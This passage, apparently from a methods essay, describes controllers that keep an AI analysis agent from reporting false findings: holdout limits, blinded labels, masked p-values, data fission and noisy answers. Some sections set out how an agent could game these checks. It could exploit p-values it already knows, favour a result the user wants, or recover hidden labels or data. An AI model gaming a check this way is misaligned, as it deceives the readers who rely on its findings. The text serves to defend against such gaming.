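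For k = 1 this is the Bonferroni correction. Every answer before the first pass is a fail, so the agent could have written down its whole sequence of hypotheses in advance by assuming that each one would fail. It could therefore only ever submit s hypotheses. With 20 submissions, the threshold is 0.0025. If the agent may continue until a second hypothesis passes, its later submissions can depend on when the first one passed. The bound then allows for 20², or 400, hypotheses, and the threshold falls to 0.000125. The test built from pooled subgroups is no longer a danger, because the agent can't tell from 20 fails which subgroups had favourable differences.

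| | Thresholdout | Generic Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Exploration average, or a noisy held-out average | Pass or fail |
| What mainly uses up the held-out data | Queries that overfit the exploration half | Hypotheses that pass |
| What it can check | Averages, and other quantities that one record barely changes | Any valid test |
| What it guarantees | Answers close to the population values | A limit on the chance of any false pass |

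An agent searching for subgroup effects will probably submit many hypotheses that looked good only by chance. Nakkiran and Błasiok argue that such hypotheses would soon exhaust Thresholdout's budget, whereas the Generic Holdout can reject a very large number of them. The Generic Holdout can't be used to estimate the size of a confirmed effect, so they suggest reserving another part of the data for this and leaving it unused until a hypothesis has passed.

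Even single-word answers reduce power, because the threshold gets stricter as the controller allows more submissions. For the subgroup whose test has 51% power on the held-out half, power falls to 28% if the controller allows five submissions and to 15% if it allows 20. Dividing the held-out half into 20 separate parts and applying the same correction would leave less than 1% power. The researcher has to set the limit before the first answer, because if the agent can ask for another submission after each fail, there is no fixed number to correct for. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that journals could hold the data and run the tests themselves, which would also keep the submission count from resetting when the researcher starts a new session or rewrites the prompt.

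## Letting the agent work on masked, blinded or noisy data

Splitting the data protects the test, but each patient's data can then be used only for exploring or only for testing. The controller can instead show the agent something about every patient and withhold only what would reveal the result. It can hide the treatment labels, mask the p-values, add noise to the outcomes, or answer the agent's questions with noisy averages.

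### Hiding the treatment labels

Suppose the controller removes the treatment column from the trial's file and gives the agent everything else. The agent can read every row, look for outliers, take logarithms and decide which patient characteristics recorded before treatment (covariates) to adjust for. It then submits a complete script. The controller restores the treatment column and runs a permutation test, which compares the real result with the results under other assignments that the trial's randomisation could have produced.

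Write Y for the outcomes, C for the covariates and W for the treatment assignments. Duan, Wasserman and Ramdas (2021), in *Interactive identification of individuals with positive treatment effect while controlling false discoveries*, consider trials that assign each patient by a coin flip. If the drug changes nobody's outcome, every patient would have had the same outcome in either group, so W is independent of Y and C. The agent's choice of analysis, Q, depends only on Y, C and the randomness in its own text generation. Knowing the choice therefore says nothing about the assignments:

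Pr(W = w | Y, C, Q) = Pr(W = w).

The controller now draws B new assignments from the trial's own randomisation scheme, applies the chosen analysis to each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of new assignments with a result at least as extreme as the real one) / (B + 1).

Under the null hypothesis, the real assignment is one more draw from the same scheme, so its result is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1. This gives Pr(p ≤ α | Q = q) ≤ α, the guarantee a reader of the agent's report needs. A trial that treats four of eight patients has 70 possible assignments. If the drug does nothing, the real assignment has a 1 in 70 chance of producing the largest difference, whatever the agent decided after reading the eight outcomes.

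Every patient contributes to this test, and blinded exploration can increase its power. Suppose a test without covariates has 80% power, and the agent finds that age and baseline blood pressure explain half the variation in the outcome. Adjusting for them multiplies the standard error by √0.5, which raises the power to about 98%.

Blinding is much less helpful for finding the subgroup that benefits. Suppose a drug raises the outcome by half a standard deviation in a subgroup of 100 patients, half of them treated. A test that uses the treatment labels would detect this 71% of the time. Without the labels, the effect shows up as a 6% increase in the variance of the outcomes, well within the variance estimate's standard error of about 14%. The subgroup's average also rises, but subgroups usually differ in their averages anyway. As Duan and colleagues point out, an analyst who sees no labels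 can't tell a large benefit from a large harm, because reversing every label would fit the outcomes equally well.

They get around this by revealing labels gradually. Their method looks for individual patients who benefited. The controller compares each patient's outcome with a prediction from the covariates, and counts the patient as positive if the difference favours the treatment. For a patient the drug didn't affect, a positive result is no more likely than a negative one. The analyst removes patients who seem unlikely to have benefited, learns their labels, and continues until (1 + negatives)/positives among the rest falls to the target false discovery rate. The controller also splits the patients in two and reveals one half's labels while the analyst works on the other, so that the analyst can see which direction is beneficial. In simulations with 500 patients and a target of 20%, this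 method kept to the target, while a standard method based on linear models exceeded it. The method identifies particular patients in the trial, but doesn't directly show who else would benefit.

### How blinding can fail

The proof requires that the treatment affect none of the columns the agent can see. If the file records side effects and dry mouth is common only among treated patients, the agent can guess most of the labels. Sorting the file by treatment group also reveals the labels. The controller can reduce this risk by showing only the outcome and information collected before treatment, with the rows in random order.

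The permutation test also has a narrow null hypothesis, that the drug affects nobody in the group tested. A drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally violates this hypothesis, even though its average effect is zero. A significant result therefore shows that the drug affected at least some patients, but a claim about its average effect needs further assumptions. The test result also reveals some information about the labels, so the controller still has to correct for repeated submissions.

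Particle physicists have long blinded their own analyses. Klein and Roodman review the methods in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2005). Physicists may avoid looking at the part of the data where a new signal would appear until they have settled the selection rules. They may also have software add a secret constant to the measured value, so they can check their work without knowing whether the answer agrees with earlier results. MacCoun and Perlmutter argue in *Blind analysis* (2015) that more fields should adopt the practice.

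To prevent the selection of subgroup 14, the controller would need a separate secret constant for each subgroup, large enough to hide the ranking. Adding the same constant to every treated patient's outcome would shift all 20 differences equally, so the largest would remain the largest.

### Masked p-values

Another approach lets the agent see how extreme each result is, but not whether it supports a discovery. Lei and Fithian (2016) developed this in *AdaPT* for long lists of hypotheses. The controller calculates a p-value for each hypothesis and shows the agent only min(p, 1 − p) and covariates that describe the hypothesis. A masked value of 0.01 means the p-value is either 0.01 or 0.99. If the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is uniform, the two are equally likely.

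The agent proposes a threshold for each hypothesis, which may depend on the covariates. The controller then counts

- R, the number of p-values at or below their thresholds;
- A, the number of p-values equally close to 1, so that a threshold of 0.05 counts those at or above 0.95.

True null hypotheses fall into the two regions equally often on average, so A estimates how many of the R findings are false. The estimated false discovery proportion is (1 + A)/R. If it is at or below the target, the controller reports the R findings. Otherwise the agent must tighten some thresholds, and the controller reveals the p-values that no longer fall in either region.

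Say that an agent searches 300 genes for effects of a drug, with a target of 10%:

| Round | What the agent does | R | A | (1 + A)/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets a threshold of 0.05 for every gene | 40 | 15 | 0.400 |
| 2 | Tightens it for genes unrelated to the drug's target | 31 | 6 | 0.226 |
| 3 | Tightens it again for genes with low activity | 24 | 1 | 0.083 |

In the second round, 18 genes leave the two regions. Nine turn out to have p-values near 0 and nine near 1, which suggests that most were null and that the agent was right to exclude them. After the third round, the estimate is 2/24, or 0.083, and the controller reports 24 findings.

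The agent can use any reasoning to choose the thresholds. Lei and Fithian don't require the analyst to explain how she picks each new threshold, or even to know exactly how she does it, so the method needs no faithful reasoning text. To see why, let V be the number of true null hypotheses among the R findings and U the number in the mirrored region. When the procedure stops, the proportion of false findings is

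V/R = [(1 + U)/R] × [V/(1 + U)] ≤ α × V/(1 + U),

because U is at most A and the estimate is at most α. For a fixed set of N true null hypotheses, each equally likely to be on either side, the expected value of V/(1 + U) is 1 − 2^(−N), which is below 1. Lei and Fithian show that it stays at or below 1 even when the analyst chooses which hypotheses to drop and when to stop, as long as the remaining ones are still masked.

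The masking seems to remove little useful information. In data on 22,283 genes, estimates from the masked p-values correlated almost perfectly with estimates from the full ones at targets below 20%. AdaPT also made more discoveries than the other methods when an informative ordering of the genes was available. This advantage disappeared when Lei and Fithian shuffled the ordering, as expected if it came from real information rather than overfitting.

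### What the masking assumes

The p-values of true null hypotheses must be independent of one another and of the remaining p-values. Independence is plausible for subgroups with different patients, but not for 300 outcomes measured on the same patients. Lei and Fithian warn that the procedure can treat chance variation shared by neighbouring hypotheses as a signal.

A null p-value must also be at least as likely to fall near 1 as in the matching range near 0, which ordinary validity doesn't guarantee. For example, a p-value that is 0.1 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise is valid, but it never equals 0.9, so the false findings at 0.1 have no mirror images for the controller to count.

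The guarantee no longer holds if the agent has seen the raw rows. Suppose that none of the 300 genes has any effect. About 15 p-values fall at or below 0.05 and another 15 at or above 0.95, so the estimate is 16/15 and the agent has to keep tightening. An agent that has read the rows can calculate the p-values and tighten the thresholds only for the 15 genes with p-values near 1. A then falls to 0 while R stays at 15, so the estimate drops to 1/15, or 0.067, and the controller reports 15 findings, all false. For one-sided tests, a table showing which group had the higher average for each gene would be enough, because it would distinguish a p-value of 0.01 from one of 0.99.

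The agent can't invent hypotheses either, because the controller has to calculate the p-values before the agent starts. It could group or prioritize genes, but it could not add a new outcome to the list.

Chao and Fithian (2021), in *AdaPT-GMM*, identify two further weaknesses. Since (1 + A)/R is never below 1/R, AdaPT can't report fewer than 1/α findings, which is 20 at a 5% target. In the trial, it could report an effect only if all 20 subgroups passed. The agent can also favour a hypothesis the user wants confirmed, by leaving its threshold at 0.5. If that hypothesis is false and there are enough other findings, the controller will still report it almost half the time. The false discovery rate for the whole list stays under control, but that gives a reader little assurance about this one claim.

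Their revised version makes the mirrored region wider than the rejection region and doesn't count high p-values as findings. In one setting, the mirrored region is three times as wide and no p-value above 0.2 can count as a finding. A p-value shown as 0.01 under masking could then be either 0.01 or 0.87. The estimate becomes (1 + A)/(3R), and the minimum number of findings at a 5% target falls from 20 to 7.

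### Masking for a short list

For the trial's 20 subgroups, a method from Duan, Ramdas and Wasserman (2020), in *Familywise Error Rate Control by Interactive Unmasking*, is more suitable. It limits the chance of any false finding and can report a single one. The controller sets a cutoff p*, and the agent sees

min(p, p*(1 − p)/(1 − p*)).

With p* = 0.025, subgroup 14's p-value of 0.01 is shown as 0.01, but a p-value of 0.61 would be too. When a null hypothesis is true, its masked value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.025 and carries no information about whether the p-value is below p*. If the drug does nothing, about eight of the other 19 subgroups will have a smaller masked value than subgroup 14, so subgroup 14 no longer looks promising in the table. A p-value of 0.0001 would still usually have the smallest masked value.

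The agent removes subgroups one at a time and learns the p-value of each one it removes. The controller stops when

1 − (1 − p*)^(N + 1) ≤ α,

where N is the number of remaining subgroups with p-values of p* or more. It then reports the remaining ones with p-values below p*. For α = 0.05 and p* = 0.025, this happens when N is 1. Suppose only subgroup 14 has a p-value below 0.025, and the agent keeps it to the end because the kidneys clear the drug. The controller stops with subgroup 14 and one other subgroup left, and reports subgroup 14, whose p-value of 0.01 would have failed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. An agent that went only by the masked values would probably have removed it earlier. The method rewards medical knowledge, because the agent can't get the same advantage by picking the luckiest result.

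### Data fission

The controller can also give the agent a noisy copy of the data and keep a second noisy copy for the test. Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Data fission*, show how to make the two copies independent. Let X be normal with mean μ and known variance σ², and let Z be independent normal noise with mean 0 and the same variance. For any positive number τ, the copies are

X + τZ, for exploring, and X − Z/τ, for testing.

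Both copies have mean μ. Their covariance is Var(X) − Var(Z) = σ² − σ² = 0, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance implies independence. The test on the second copy is therefore valid whatever the agent did with the first, such as drawing plots, removing outliers or following a hunch.

In the trial, X can be the difference in subgroup 14, measured in standard errors. A p-value of 0.01 corresponds to X = 2.6. With τ = 1 and a noise value of 0.9, the agent sees 3.5 and the test copy is 1.7, with a standard error of √2, which gives p = 0.23. If the noise value were −0.9, the agent would see 1.7, and the test copy of 3.5 would give p = 0.013. The test result depends partly on a random draw, so the controller has to draw only once. An agent that received many copies, each with new noise, could also average them and recover X.

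Exploration uses 1/(1 + τ²) of the information. When τ = 1, this is half, and the method has the same power as holding out half the patients. An agent that picks the most extreme noisy difference then finds the one real effect 22% of the time, as before. When τ = 2, four-fifths of the information is left for the test.

Fission does better than splitting when a few patients strongly affect the results. In one simulation, Leiner and colleagues used 16 observations and 20 covariates, with one observation far from the rest. Splitting puts that observation in only one half of the data, while fission puts a noisy version of it in both copies. Both methods controlled errors, but fission gave narrower confidence intervals and identified more of the relevant covariates. With larger samples and no extreme observation, the two methods performed about equally well.

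### When the variance or the distribution is unknown

The method's weak point is that it requires a known variance. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) calculates, for a closely related method, the effect of giving the noise the wrong variance. For the two copies above, this implies a covariance of σ² − σ̃², where σ̃² is the variance of the noise. Too little noise leaves a positive correlation, so a lucky result looks good in both copies. If σ̃² is half of σ² and τ = 1, the correlation is one third. An agent that picks the most extreme of 20 subgroups then gets about 10% false positives instead of 5%, even if the final test uses the correct standard error.

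The controller can usually estimate the variance well for averages over large subgroups. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) applies these methods in a similar setting, where each area has one estimate and the analyst treats its variance as known. Individual patients' outcomes are harder to handle, because they may not be normal and one extreme value can appear in both copies. An analyst may also form groups from the data and then test the differences between them, as an agent might with subgroups it defines. For that setting, *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) notes that both methods need a known scale parameter for normal data, and that thinning also needs one for the negative binomial, a common model of counts.

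If the number of hospital admissions in a subgroup follows a Poisson distribution, the controller can split the admissions between two copies of the data by flipping a coin for each one. The two counts are independent, and the controller doesn't need to estimate a variance. For yes-or-no outcomes, Leiner and colleagues' method flips some answers at random, and the agent sees the altered set. The original answers are not independent of this set, so the test has to account for what the agent saw. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024), in *Discussion of "Data fission"*, object that the original paper gives little guidance on how to do so in practice. They provide some for logistic regression, the usual model for such outcomes, and describe independent splits for many other distributions.

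### Noisy answers instead of data

In the last arrangement, the agent receives no rows. It asks questions such as "What share of treated patients in subgroup 14 recovered?", and the controller answers with an average plus random noise. Thresholdout protects a held-out file in this way, but here the noise protects the whole dataset. The controller chooses the noise to satisfy differential privacy, so that one patient's record barely changes the distribution of the answers.

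Dwork and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why this limits selection. For a dataset s and an analysis q,

Pr(S = s | Q = q) / Pr(S = s) = Pr(Q = q | S = s) / Pr(Q = q).

The ratio on the right-hand side compares how often the agent chooses q on this dataset with how often it chooses q overall. Under differential privacy, changing one patient's data can barely change this ratio, and with enough noise the ratio stays close to 1 for most datasets. A result that would be very unlikely for every analysis fixed in advance then remains unlikely for the analysis the agent chose.

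This protection is strong only when the noise is large. Suppose the controller adds noise to the 20 subgroup differences, the agent picks the most extreme one, and the controller tests it on the original data at the 0.05 level. If the noise is as large as the standard error, the false positive rate for a useless drug is still about 29%. Fission with the same noise would keep it at 5%, because it tests only the part of the result that the agent's copy doesn't reveal. If the noise is three times the standard error, the rate falls to about 9.5%, but the table becomes much less useful. When one subgroup has a real effect that a full test would detect 80% of the time, the agent picks that subgroup only about one time in eight.

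Noise helps mainly when the agent asks many questions, each depending on earlier answers. Smith compares how many records different methods need to keep all answers equally accurate. With exact averages, a hundred times as many questions can require a hundred times as many records. Splitting the data into one part per question requires slightly more. With suitably noisy answers, about ten times as many records are enough. But the privacy protection weakens roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of answers, so the controller has to set a limit and stop answering when the agent reaches it.

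### What each restricted view gives up

| | What the agent may read | What is guaranteed | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | All outcomes and covariates, without treatment labels | A valid test of no effect on anyone, whatever the agent chooses | Little sign of which subgroup benefits; no checks that compare the groups |
| Masked p-values | Covariates and a disguised p-value for each listed hypothesis | A limit on the false discovery rate or on the chance of any false finding | No raw rows or new hypotheses; needs independent p-values |
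| Data fission | Every row or estimate, with noise added | A valid test of any choice, if the distribution and variance are right | Lower power; noise hides small errors |
| Noisy answers | Averages with noise | Answers close to the population values, and a limit on selection | No rows; needs many patients |

These methods can differ greatly in power even when the agent already favours the right subgroup for medical reasons. For an effect that a full test would detect 80% of the time, power stays at 80% with a blinded agent. It falls to about 71% with interactive unmasking at a cutoff of 0.025, provided the agent keeps that subgroup until the end, and to 51% with fission at τ = 1.

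Data errors may be a bigger practical problem than power. A blinded agent can find a patient aged 430 or a duplicated record, but it can't tell that a hospital swapped its treatment codes. If a clinic recorded the treated patients' outcomes in different units, the agent would see two clusters and might not know why. With fission, the agent could still notice a gross error but would miss subtler signs such as suspicious rounding. Differentially private answers are designed to hide individual records, so they would also hide the patient aged 430.

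The controller could reduce these losses by dividing the work between two agents. The first would clean the raw file without seeing the treatment labels and choose the transformations and covariates. The controller would then calculate the subgroup results and show the second agent only masked p-values or noisy estimates. The first agent could pass on everything it learned, because it never saw the labels. Errors that involve the labels would still be found only after the test, and correcting them would mean reporting a second analysis that is no longer blind.

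The experiments on these methods used conventional algorithms, not language-model agents. Duan and colleagues describe a role for "a computer program acting on the human's behalf", but their simulations used a random forest, a standard prediction method. Leiner and colleagues used the lasso, which selects variables for a regression. These results support the error guarantees, but they don't show how well a language model would choose from masked or noisy data. The closest designs tested with language models, POPPER and DISCO, don't show the agent a disguised version of every observation. POPPER's design agent sees table and column names but no data, and DISCO reduces earlier e-values to coarse categories.

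Researchers could easily test blinding by repeating the employment experiment of Gunsilius and colleagues without the treatment column and running a permutation test of each agent's chosen analysis. The rate of significant findings, which was 54% to 98% with the column, should fall to about 5%. A higher rate would mean the agent had found the labels some other way or the controller had made a mistake.
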